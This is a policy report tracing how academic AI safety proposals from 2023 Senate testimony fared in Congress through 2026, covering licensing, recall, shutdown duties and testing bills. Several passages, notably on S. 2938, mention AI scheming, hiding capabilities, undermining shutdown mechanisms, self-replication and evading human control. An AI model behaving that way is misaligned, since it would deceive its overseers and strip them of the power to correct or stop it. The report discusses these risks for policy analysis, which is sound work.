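# What Became of Academic Witnesses' AI Safety Proposals in the US Congress

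## What did the academic witnesses ask Congress to do?

In 2023 the United States Congress held several hearings on how to regulate artificial intelligence. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released the previous November, had shown the public what large language models (programs trained to predict text) could do, and members of both parties wanted rules before the technology spread further. Two academic witnesses brought long lists of safety proposals: Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning. They asked for government licences for AI developers, bans on certain AI behaviours, compulsory withdrawal of dangerous systems, public money for safety research, supervision of computing power and an international agreement. Over the next three years, parts of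 that list appeared in bills, budgets and state laws, often much altered.

### The hearing of 25 July 2023

Both men testified on the same afternoon before the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. The committee's web page for the hearing, *Oversight of A.I* (2023), lists one other witness, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic.

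Blumenthal wanted to move from general principles to enforceable law, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the printed record of the session. Four days before the session, the White House had announced voluntary safety commitments by seven AI companies, which he welcomed but called unspecific and unenforceable. Before any witness spoke, he said that the country needed a regulatory agency, and he listed licensing for high-risk AI development and testing by outside parties among the ideas on which he saw bipartisan agreement forming. Russell later endorsed those ideas as ones the subcommittee had already discussed. The professors therefore added reasons and detail to ideas the senators were already considering, including licensing, and proposed several measures missing from Blumenthal's opening list, such as recall and a shutdown duty.

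Blumenthal never explained why two of the three seats went to professors, but his remarks suggest some reasons. He introduced Bengio as one of the godfathers of AI and Russell as a scholar whose work had shaped the European Union's AI Act, and he said more than once that Congress could not leave companies to police themselves. When Senator Amy Klobuchar asked why researchers should get access to social media data, Bengio answered that many academics have no commercial ties and have reputations to keep, which makes them a decent, if imperfect, yardstick. All three witnesses had signed a May 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and the senators heard from nobody that afternoon who doubted that risk.

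### How the two professors reasoned

In *Written Testimony*, Russell asked Congress for a short list of things that no AI system may do, with providers required to show that their products do not do them. For most of the field's history, he explained, engineers built AI systems out of parts they understood. Current systems come out of training as circuits with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers how the systems work. He argued that Congress therefore cannot ban exactly the systems that threaten humanity, because no one knows how to describe them, or prescribe a safe design, as regulators do for nuclear reactors, because no one has one. He objected to the repeated claim that AI is impossible to regulate, and wrote that food safety experts had assured him that far more regulations cover sandwiches. He acknowledged that a system could comply with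 every item on the list and still cause harm.

Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony*, argued that whether an AI system could do great harm depends on four conditions: who has access to it, whether its goals match what people intend (the "alignment" problem), how much raw intellectual power it has, and how far it can act on the world. He wanted government to intervene on all four. During questions, he estimated that good regulation might cut the probability of a rogue AI by a factor of 100, but he didn't show how he reached that number, so it deserves little weight. He made the stronger point that rules never bring the risk to zero, especially with people who ignore them, so society also needs defences.

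Neither Bengio nor Russell based his case on a specific date for human-level AI. Bengio thought it could arrive within two decades and possibly within a few years. Russell doubted that more data and computing power alone would produce it, and he listed several breakthroughs that were still needed. But he recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, and that Leo Szilard had invented the nuclear chain reaction the next morning.

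### Six families of proposals

Sorted by what Congress would have had to enact, the requests fall into six families.

1. Licences, and an agency to issue them. Russell called the licensing of providers a prerequisite for effective regulation and played down the burden: an American restaurant needs about ten permits, and some 50,000 new ones open every year regardless. Bengio wanted licences for individuals as well as companies, on the model of airline pilots and holders of security clearances, and he would have let only licence holders reach the code and trained versions of the most capable models. He added independent audits and a paper trail of safety analysis before training, before release and afterwards. Both men wanted one agency with the power to write rules, since a statute on AI goes out of date quickly. Russell's example was the European Union, which had to add a whole new section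 on language models while its AI Act was still in draft. Amodei had no preference between a new agency and an old one with more authority, provided that somebody soon tested new models before their release.

2. Red lines, meaning behaviour that the law forbids outright, whatever its benefits. From the standpoint of technical safety Russell named self-replication and breaking into other computers. He added help with biological or chemical weapons, defamation of real people, and the leaking of secrets that had slipped into the training data, and he wanted a separate ban on algorithms that can decide to kill. Bengio drew his lines elsewhere. He asked for criminal law against developing, as well as deploying, systems with dangerous capabilities, and for strict rules or bans on highly advanced systems whose training method risks giving them goals of their own, until someone shows them to be safe.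 His example of such a method was reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The gap between the two approaches matters for anyone drafting a bill. Self-replication is an event, and an inspector can recognise it. A dangerous capability is a potential, which someone has to define and measure first. Bengio's clause was also potentially very wide, because the last phase of ChatGPT's training, as Russell explained in his own testimony, was already a form of reinforcement learning.

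3. Recall and shutdown. A system that crosses a line should leave the market immediately, Russell wrote, possibly with a fine for the provider. He paired this with a "termination obligation", an idea he took from guidelines that the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, had published in 2018. A provider would have to build in a mechanism that demonstrably shuts down the system and every copy of it, and would have to use that mechanism under set conditions, such as self-replication.

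He made a financial argument for recall. By his figures in the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, start-ups seeking human-level AI were receiving roughly $10 billion a month, about ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic science. He argued that no agency could match that, but that a company that cannot sell its product until it proves the fault will never recur has every reason to spend its own money on understanding the product. Amodei accepted the need for recall because unsafe systems will sometimes pass tests. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, also liked the idea but warned that consumers often ignore recalls.

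Open-source models are especially hard to control because anyone can download a copy and the developer cannot recall it. In *Written Statement*, submitted to a Senate forum on 6 December, Russell (2023) proposed that every copy register itself and carry termination code that a regulator can trigger. He did not explain what would stop a user from deleting that code, and the same statement describes the safety training of open models as trivially easy to remove. Bengio's proposal at the July hearing, to stop releasing large trained models, was cruder and probably more workable.

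4. Public safety research. The NSF had just started a small programme on safe learning systems, but foundations and private donors paid for most work in the field, including part of that programme, Russell reported. He wanted far more federal money, and he passed on a suggestion for an international body comparable to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Bengio asked for parity. Governments and companies should spend at least as much on safety as the world spends on making AI more capable, an effort Bengio likened to the space programme. He also wanted something that Russell had not proposed, a network of highly secure laboratories to develop countermeasures against hostile AI. They would be non-profit, spread over several countries and under multilateral oversight. One reason for the spread was scientific, because nobody knows which line of research will work. The other was political.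 A government that is democratic today may not stay so, he told the senators, and it should not be the only one with power over a superhuman machine.

5. Oversight of computing power. Bengio asked developers to register any advanced model whose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations spent on training it, exceeds a set threshold. He gave no figure. Russell wanted a register of hardware and possibly of large training runs, and then went much further. Only a handful of producers make high-end chips, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars, so a criminal who is shut out of the legal supply cannot simply build his own. Russell proposed to use that bottleneck by making chips refuse any program that lacks an authorised signature and, later, any program that lacks a mathematical proof of its own safety which the chip can check. He admitted that this would be a huge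 undertaking. He also recommended the proof version on the ground that it would do without "cumbersome" licensing authorities, which sits a little oddly beside his request for licences.

6. International coordination. Bengio called for a treaty and a United Nations agency on the pattern of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. National regulators would enforce minimum global standards, and trade barriers would press reluctant countries to comply. At the hearing he separated two circles: safety rules, to be settled with everyone and with China before anyone else, and countermeasures, to be shared only with allies, perhaps beginning with the G7. Russell also thought an international body essential but left its model open, with the agencies for civil aviation and shipping as alternatives to the IAEA. Every state wants AI to stay under human control, he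 reasoned, so agreement should be possible, as it was on the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. That is optimistic. States that share an interest in safe AI also compete to have the strongest AI first, and Bengio's plan at least tried to lower the risk of an arms race.

Near the end of the hearing, Hawley asked each witness for one or two things Congress should do right away. Their answers, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, show the professors' priorities better than their long lists do. Russell chose the agency and taking rule-breaking systems off the market. Bengio agreed and added heavy investment in safety. Amodei chose testing and auditing. None of them named a treaty or a register of computing power.

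Both professors also asked for labels on machine-made content, among other things. Russell wanted people to have a right to know whether they are talking to a person or a machine, and researchers to have access to social media companies' data. Bengio wanted every social media account tied to a human being who had shown identification in person. These requests were part of arguments about online platforms that the subcommittee had been having for years, and they would have needed different bills.

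### Marcus and Hartzog

Two other professors appeared before the same subcommittee that year. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, testified on 16 May alongside executives of OpenAI and IBM, according to the witness list in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023). Marcus, known as a sceptic of the industry's claims, agreed with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that a government agency for AI was needed, according to Gizmodo's *An AI Skeptic Agreed With Altman on the Idea of a Government*. OpenAI and IBM both invited federal oversight but disagreed over whether it required a new agency, according to Fox News' *Altman discusses his ‘greatest fears’ for AI at Senate hearing* (2023).

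Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, followed on 12 September and challenged the other witnesses' proposals. In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, Hartzog (2023) described transparency rules, bias reduction, ethical principles, individual choice, audits, assessments and certifications as "AI half-measures". He said that all of them are necessary but dangerous on their own, because they persuade lawmakers that the job is finished. He drew his evidence from privacy and consumer law, where he said companies had turned similar procedural checks into box-ticking and carried on with business as before. He also argued that making a system more accurate or less biased is not enough, since a tool that works well is more attractive to anyone who wants to abuse it.

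That objection applies to Amodei's testing regime and Bengio's audits if Congress were to enact them without the bans that Bengio attached. It applies less to Russell, whose red lines came with removal from the market. Hartzog wanted lawmakers to go beyond half-measures by holding developers accountable for their design choices, imposing duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality on the companies that build and use AI, requiring a sound justification before anyone deploys it, and banning the most dangerous designs. In Boston University's *We Need Stronger Safeguards from Artificial Intelligence*, he complained that lawmakers who go straight to guardrails never ask "whether particular AI systems should exist at all." He therefore belongs with the witnesses who wanted red lines, but for a different reason. He worried about what powerful people and companies do with AI, and his case did not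 depend on a machine escaping control. Neither Bengio nor Russell listed anything like his duties of loyalty and care.

### From testimony to law

Testimony has no legal force, so a professor's request can become law only if a member of Congress adopts it. Often the member first publishes a framework, an outline of intended legislation with no bill number or legal standing. Blumenthal and Hawley announced one on 8 September 2023, about six weeks after the July hearing. *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI*, a summary by the law firm Kilpatrick, lists a licensing regime first among the framework's contents.

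A member introduces a bill and becomes its sponsor. Other members can easily add their names as cosponsors, and the number who do is a rough measure of support. The chamber then refers the bill to a committee. If the chair agrees, the committee holds a markup, where members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Most bills never get a markup. A bill the committee approves needs time on the floor, which the majority's leaders control, and in the Senate it usually needs 60 of 100 votes to end debate. The other chamber must pass the same text, and the president must sign it, unless two thirds of both chambers override a veto. Hawley was referring to this process when he complained in July 2023 that the Senate talked a great deal about large technology companies but put no meaningful legislation about them on the floor.

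Few bills become law, whatever their subject. Members of the 118th Congress, which sat from January 2023 to January 2025, introduced more than 16,000 bills, and 274 measures became public law, fewer than 2 in 100. That an AI safety bill died in committee is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that Congress considered the idea and rejected it.

The count also misses a good deal, because a bill's text can become law as part of another bill. The most important bills for this are the defence authorisation act and appropriations. Congress passes the defence act every year to set policy for the armed forces, and it also collects hundreds of loosely related provisions. Congress must also pass appropriations, which fund the government and can create a research programme or deprive an agency of money without a separate vote on AI. A sponsor whose own bill has stalled often tries to add a few paragraphs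 of it to one of these. Tracing a proposal therefore means following its wording as well as its bill number.

In the 118th Congress, Democrats held the Senate and Republicans the House, so nothing could pass without votes from both parties. Republicans won both chambers and the presidency in November 2024. In the 119th Congress, which opened in January 2025, they chair every committee, and Blumenthal no longer runs the subcommittee where Russell and Bengio testified. The only witnesses at a prominent Senate hearing on AI in May 2025 were company executives.

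Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends. Sponsors may reintroduce the same text, but it gets a new number, loses its cosponsors and starts over in committee. The AI bills of 2023 and 2024 that had not become law lapsed in January 2025, and those now pending will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless they pass first.

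## What became of the licensing agency?

Congress has not created a licensing agency for AI, and none of the plans for one has reached a committee vote. Blumenthal and Hawley came closest to a bipartisan agreement in September 2023, when they put licensing at the top of their framework. Later plans either dropped licensing but kept an office to review models, or kept licensing but came from progressives and had little chance of winning Republican votes.

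### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

The text that Senator Blumenthal's office published would have required companies to register with an independent oversight body if they built sophisticated general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a developer would have had to give the body information about its models and run programmes for risk management, testing before release, data governance (control over the data that goes into a model) and reporting harmful incidents.

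The oversight body could have audited any company that applied for a license. Blumenthal and Hawley suggested that Congress consider letting state attorneys general enforce the rules alongside the body, and wanted injured people to be able to sue. The body would also have kept a public database of models and incidents and reported on AI's effects on employment. Strong conflict-of-interest rules were meant to stop its staff from favoring the industry or leaving to work for it.

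The licence mostly required good procedures. A developer could have maintained all four programmes and still released a model whose workings nobody understood, which is close to what Hartzog meant by half-measures. The framework had no list of forbidden behaviours like Russell's and no power of recall.

It also left most of the hard drafting for later. The senators did not say how capable a model had to be to count as sophisticated, whether a company needed a separate licence for each model, or whether it needed the licence before training or only before release. They gave no grounds for refusing or revoking a licence and no rule for models that anyone can download. Even sympathetic readers noticed these gaps. *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that favoured licensing, called for specific criteria in any eventual bill. CSET,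 a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, also wrote that licensing would need definitions first.

Blumenthal presented the framework as a draft at the hearing on 12 September. He said that neither he nor Hawley had "pride of ownership" in it and that they wanted detailed advice for a bill, according to *Oversight of AI* (2023), an account of the hearing by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, called the framework a strong and positive step. William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, agreed that developers should not release models before they are safe but dismissed uncontrollable general AI as science fiction. Blumenthal hoped to have a "detailed legislative proposal" by the end of the year, Inside Privacy reported.

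No such bill appeared. A year later, *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, still contained the original outline. Neither senator seems to have publicly explained why they stopped. Hawley may never have been fully convinced of the need for an agency. At the May 2023 hearing, he told Sam Altman that federal agencies usually end up captured by the interests they are meant to watch, and asked why Congress shouldn't simply let people sue. When the pair returned to frontier models in September 2025, they proposed a compulsory federal testing programme with heavy daily fines for anyone who skipped it (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025).

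### The Romney group narrows the idea

Four other senators proposed licensing on national security grounds. In April 2024, Mitt Romney (Republican, Utah), Jack Reed (Democrat, Rhode Island), Jerry Moran (Republican, Kansas) and Angus King (independent, Maine) published a framework that dealt only with biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers. A developer would have needed a licence before releasing a frontier model, and the type of licence would have determined how widely it could share the model. The senators left open whether a new agency or an existing one should issue the licences.

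The bill they introduced in December with Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, no longer included the licence. S. 5616, U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, headed by a presidential nominee confirmed by the Senate. Eight other federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, would each have lent it staff for at least a year. The bill authorised $50 million.

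Within a year, the office would design a standard evaluation for models above a compute threshold. The test would measure how far a model raised chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risk above the bill's baseline of what a person could do without such a model. The developer would run the test itself and send in the results with written notice that it meant to release the model. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Hassan's office, calls this a "take-home test". The office could then open a review, which it would have to finish within 90 days of accepting the notice. If it found that the developer had not done enough against those risks, it could forbid the release. The developer could ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Anyone who knowingly released a forbidden model would face up to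 ten years in prison, and other breaches would carry fines of up to $1 million a day.

The Romney bill required a developer to test its model and notify the agency, but not to obtain a licence. Senator Hassan's office described a "presumption of approval" and compared the process to CFIUS, the committee of federal agencies that screens foreign investments for security risks. The difference from a licence matters most when an agency is slow, short of staff or led by people who dislike the job, because if the agency didn't respond, the developer could release the model under the Romney bill but not under a licensing law.

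The text also did not expressly require developers to wait for a review to finish before releasing a model. It prohibited only the release of models that the office had already forbidden. The Secretary of Commerce could have closed this gap by setting timelines in regulations, but was not required to. The gap might have been tolerable for a model offered through a company's own website, since the company could switch off access, but if a downloadable model was prohibited after its release, the copies already downloaded could not be recalled.

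The office could not have made developers test for anything beyond the named risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the bill in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, where MacKenzie called it a safeguard against both misuse and misalignment. This overstates the bill's protection against misalignment, because reviewers would have considered a model that pursues its own goals only if the danger took the form of weapons or cyber risk. Other dangers from such a model would have been left to the office's studies of "unforeseen challenges", due to Congress every two years.

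Romney introduced the bill on 19 December 2024, fifteen days before the 118th Congress ended and he retired. He called it a starting point for discussion with the incoming administration. One Republican, two Democrats and one independent cosponsored it. The bill lapsed without a hearing, and the American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024), lists no action after its introduction.

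### Commissions without licences

Other members wanted a new agency that would not issue permits. Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, reintroduced his Digital Platform Commission Act in May 2023, after revising it to cover AI-generated content. The bill would have created a five-member federal commission with power to write rules for large online platforms. The commission would have supervised companies already in business, much as the Federal Communications Commission does with broadcasters and telephone companies, but it would not have decided whether a new model could go on sale.

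Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, made a more modest proposal. His National AI Commission Act of June 2023, written with the Republican Ken Buck, would have created a commission of 20 experts, chosen from both parties' lists, to study AI and recommend how to regulate it. The commission would have had no power over companies. Lieu argued that Congress did not yet know enough to design a regulator. That was a fair assessment, but waiting for the commission would have delayed any rule by at least a year or two. Neither bill became law.

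Lieu has since moved towards direct rules. In November 2026, just after House Democrats elected him to their fourth-ranking post, he was drafting what he called "a strong AI testing, auditing and disclosure bill", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). His reported plan does not involve a licence, and neither does the FRONTIER Act, the main bipartisan House bill on frontier models.

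### Licensing returns in 2026

Ro Khanna, a Democrat who represents Silicon Valley, revived the licensing proposal in late September 2026, when he gave CNBC a summary of a planned Human Control Over AI Act. Stan (2026) reported in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that a new federal agency would license both the training and the deployment of frontier models, and that independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report to the agency. Companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model, and employees who disabled safeguards would face criminal charges. Because it covers training, the plan is closer in scope to Bengio's testimony than anything Blumenthal and Hawley wrote. Stan had not seen the bill itself and so could not check how the agency would decide on licence applications.

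Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced actual bills a few days earlier. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies would need its authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models and its approval before deploying them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* explains that the bill would also halt advanced development until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. Whoever controls the department's budget and appointments could therefore prolong the pause indefinitely by leaving posts empty. Supporters may not mind, but this is a serious flaw for anyone who wants licensing so that development can go ahead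 under supervision.

The executive branch has ruled out a licensing agency. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 rejects mandatory licensing of new models before their release, The Standard reported. The legislative framework the White House sent to Congress in March 2026 relies on existing agencies for oversight, according to Digital Health Insights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026).

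The midterm elections of November 2026 changed who will run the committees. From January, Democrats will hold the Senate by 56 to 44 and have at least 259 seats in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They will still be four votes short of ending debate in the Senate and far short of overriding a veto. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) found the party split in June between compromise with Republicans and sweeping regulation. Committee jurisdiction is another obstacle. Sanders's bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and Casar's to House Oversight, while the 2023 framework had come out of Judiciary. Lau and colleagues noted that some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdiction. A new department would raise the same dispute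 over which committee oversees it.

### The case for licensing

Supporters argue first that Congress lacks the expertise to oversee AI itself. Khanna (2026), in *AI for the People*, called for a federal agency modelled on those for nuclear energy and aviation, because voluntary cooperation with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, was not enough. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, cited the same lack of expertise as a reason not to regulate AI federally, saying Congress is "obviously less qualified" than the people building the technology (quoted in Common Dreams, *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*). But members of Congress also lack the expertise to inspect nuclear reactors, and they addressed that by paying specialists to do it.

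The better objection is that government may fail to recruit the specialists. CAISI had no permanent leader in August 2026, as Khanna himself complained in a letter announced in House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026). The Romney bill tried to address this by letting the office hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules on pay and dismissal. Still, the need for expertise is an argument for having an agency, which can learn a great deal from compulsory testing without issuing licences.

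The professors preferred an agency's rules to a statute because an agency can act faster than Congress. Speed matters because AI changes quickly. GPT-4, the framework's example of a sophisticated model, was far behind the frontier by 2026. But an agency can still be slow. The Romney office would have had a year to write its first standards, and the Commerce Department could only have recommended changes to the definition of a covered model, leaving the decision to Congress. The Sanders–Casar bill is better designed on this point because the department's secretary would adjust the threshold every year. Companies can also challenge any rule in court, where agencies have been weaker since June 2024. The Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute that month, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*.

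The strongest reason to prefer a licence to the alternatives is that it puts the burden of proof on the provider, as Russell wanted. A draft bill from Anthropic, reported in October 2026, would put the burden on the government instead. Before a model could be halted, the Commerce Department would have to persuade federal judges in Washington that it posed an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. A government that has to prove imminence will tend to act too late, especially if the evidence is on the company's computers.

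It is much less clear what the provider would have to prove. If a regulator took the burden literally and asked for proof that a large model is safe in general, it could not license any. If it accepted test results and paperwork instead, the provider would be proving that it had done the tests. That would still be useful, because the company would have to pay for testing and could not profit from failing to look for problems.

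### The case against licensing

Critics say licences protect the companies that already have them. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist at Stanford University who co-founded Google's deep learning team, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large technology companies were stoking fear of extinction because they didn't want to compete with open-source models. Altman's request for a licensing agency and Microsoft's praise for the framework are consistent with his claim but don't prove it, since a company can want rules for more than one reason. Anthropic would presumably have gained from a licence that kept newcomers out, yet it has drafted a bill without one.

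How much a licence would favour incumbents depends on its scope. The 2023 framework had no size threshold and covered facial recognition, a market with many smaller firms, so the objection that licensing favours incumbents is reasonable there. The Romney bill covered only models that are very expensive to train, and companies that can afford the training can also afford to apply for a licence. Khanna's insurance requirement could be harder on newcomers, because insurers have little basis for pricing a catastrophe that has never happened and may prefer wealthier customers.

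The open-source objection is stronger. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that malicious users would ignore licences, that falling training costs would make the rule harder to enforce, and that a few approved companies would gain power. They were too pessimistic about enforcement for the very largest models, which still need enormous data centres that are hard to hide. But the way a bill is drafted can seriously harm small developers. The Romney bill counted anyone who fine-tuned a covered model, or trained it further, as a developer of that model. A university group that adapted a very large open model and posted the result would have faced the same testing duties and fines as the company that built it. An exemption for minor changes would help, although minor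 changes can also remove a model's safety training.

The Trump administration's main complaint is delay, usually with competition from China in mind. Under the Romney bill, a developer whose model failed, and who then sought a second review and appealed, could have waited about nine months if every official used the full time allowed. That is long in an industry where leading companies release new models every few months. Most applicants would have waited at most 90 days, and the process could have overlapped with the testing that large developers already do. Whether three months matters in a race with China depends on how close the race is and whether the United States would want the model released at all.

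Unclear standards are the hardest problem, and one that supporters concede. A licensing officer needs to know what counts as a pass. Romney and his colleagues got a workable answer by asking only whether a model makes it easier to build a weapon or attack a computer network, which evaluators can design experiments to test. Evaluators had no comparable test for whether a model would escape human control, the danger that had brought Russell and Bengio to the Senate, and the bill did not require one.

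## Did mandatory government testing replace licensing?

Mandatory government testing largely replaced licensing in Congress's bipartisan proposals, but none of them has passed. The Romney bill proposed a test instead of a licence, and later bills kept the test but differed over who should run it. These proposals are closer to the testing and auditing that Amodei asked for in July 2023 than to what either professor wanted.

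Testing has supporters on both sides of the argument. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, named disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing as ideas that both large developers and safety advocates already back. Testing is also easier to legislate than licensing because members can vote to have a model tested without first agreeing on what counts as a pass, a problem that licensing proposals never solved.

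### Companies that certify themselves

The first and weakest version was the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (S. 3312). John Thune, a South Dakota Republican who has since become Senate majority leader, introduced it in November 2023 with Klobuchar and four other senators. The bill classified AI systems by use, regardless of how powerful they were. Companies that used AI in critical infrastructure, criminal justice or biometric identification would have had to test their systems against Commerce Department standards and certify their own compliance. Companies that used AI for decisions about jobs, housing or credit would only have had to submit a transparency report to the department.

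The certification rules would not have covered a new general-purpose model until someone used it for one of the listed purposes. Even then, the company would have assessed its own compliance. The bill still got further than any licensing plan has. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it in July 2024, but it lapsed at the end of that Congress without a vote in the full Senate.

### A test run by the Energy Department

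On 29 September 2025, two years after their licensing framework, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would have the government do the testing. The bill would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The senators presumably chose the Department of Energy because it runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, which have supercomputers, secure buildings and staff with security clearances.

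The bill covers any AI system whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would take about 29 days to reach that total, so the bill covers only very large training runs. The Secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. That is a weakness because, as better algorithms let developers reach the same level of ability with less computing power, a fixed threshold will gradually miss models as dangerous as the ones the senators had in mind.

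On request, a developer would have to hand over the system's code, its training data, its weights (the numbers learned in training, which are enough to run a copy), the software that operates it, and details of its design. Anyone who takes steps to start a covered training run counts as a developer, so the duty begins early. This access would let government scientists examine a model far more closely than a company's customers can. It would also give one department the weights of several leading models, and the bill contains no rules for guarding them.

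The programme would use those materials to estimate how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The bill comes closer to Russell's and Bengio's worries than the Romney bill did, because its list of incidents includes loss of human control and "scheming", in which a system deceives its designers or operators, for instance by hiding its capabilities or undermining a shutdown mechanism. The list also covers weapons and threats to critical infrastructure. Testers would have to use methods at least as strong as those they expect outsiders to use to get around a model's safeguards.

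Some of the definitions are far too broad. Loss of control, for example, includes a system behaving contrary to its instructions, which most chatbot users have seen. Another kind of incident is a significant erosion of civil liberties, competition and healthy labour markets, which no laboratory could measure before people start using the product. These flaws matter less than they would in a licensing law, because a developer's right to release its model doesn't depend on the test results.

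The bill forbids anyone to deploy a covered system unless they take part in the programme and have supplied what the Secretary requested, but it does not require the system to pass. The department would send the developer a formal report on the risks and recommend ways to contain them, and the developer could ignore the report and release the model. The text sets no deadline for starting or finishing a test, and it doesn't expressly make a developer wait for the results. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described a bill that would force developers to submit models for government testing before putting them on the market, and the department might well run the programme that way.

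Anyone who stayed out of the programme, or deployed a system without complying, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Fines for thirty days would total at least $30 million, or $60 million if a court treated refusing to participate and deploying anyway as separate violations. That isn't much for a leading developer. Sherwood News reported in 2026 that OpenAI's finance chief put its annualised revenue for 2025 at more than $20 billion, which makes $30 million about 13 hours of revenue. Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the figure had risen to nearly $70 billion. If so, the same fine would be less than four hours of revenue.

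The $1 million daily penalty is a minimum. A court could impose more, but the bill contains no guidance on how much more and no express power to order a model off the market. A company might decide to pay if it expected a month's lead over its rivals to be worth more than $30 million.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill kept licensing as an option. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, using the test results to recommend standards, certification and "licensing requirements". The plan would also outline automatic monitoring of AI hardware and propose a new agency if one seemed necessary. The programme would develop options, including nationalisation, for use if superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The Secretary would update the plan every year, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

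It makes sense to collect evidence before writing a licensing standard, but the timetable is very tight. If the department used its full 90 days to set up the programme, it would have only 270 days to test models and draft a permanent system of regulation. The bill authorises no money for either task.

Blumenthal was the bill's only original cosponsor. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and no committee vote on it has come to light.

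### Private inspectors with a federal licence

The main House bill, U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), gives most of the inspecting to private organisations. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. Two days earlier, the White House had issued an executive order asking for early access to AI models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. As a single bill, the draft might have gone to as many as eight House committees, Saxena reported, so they split it up and introduced the safety rules on 23 July as H.R. 9925.

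The bill uses the same compute threshold as S. 2938, but the duties grow with the size of the developer. Any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold must publish a report when it releases a new model, including the results of any risk assessment. It must also report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

A developer moves up a tier if, over three years, it has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must then publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, register with the department and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, because a model helped with weapons, committed certain crimes without meaningful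 human oversight, or evaded human control.

The top tier is for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. They must also retain an "independent verification organization", a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. The auditor checks whether the company follows its plan, while the assessor judges whether the plan and the company's safeguards are good enough. The assessor's job is more important because a company can fully comply with a plan that is inadequate.

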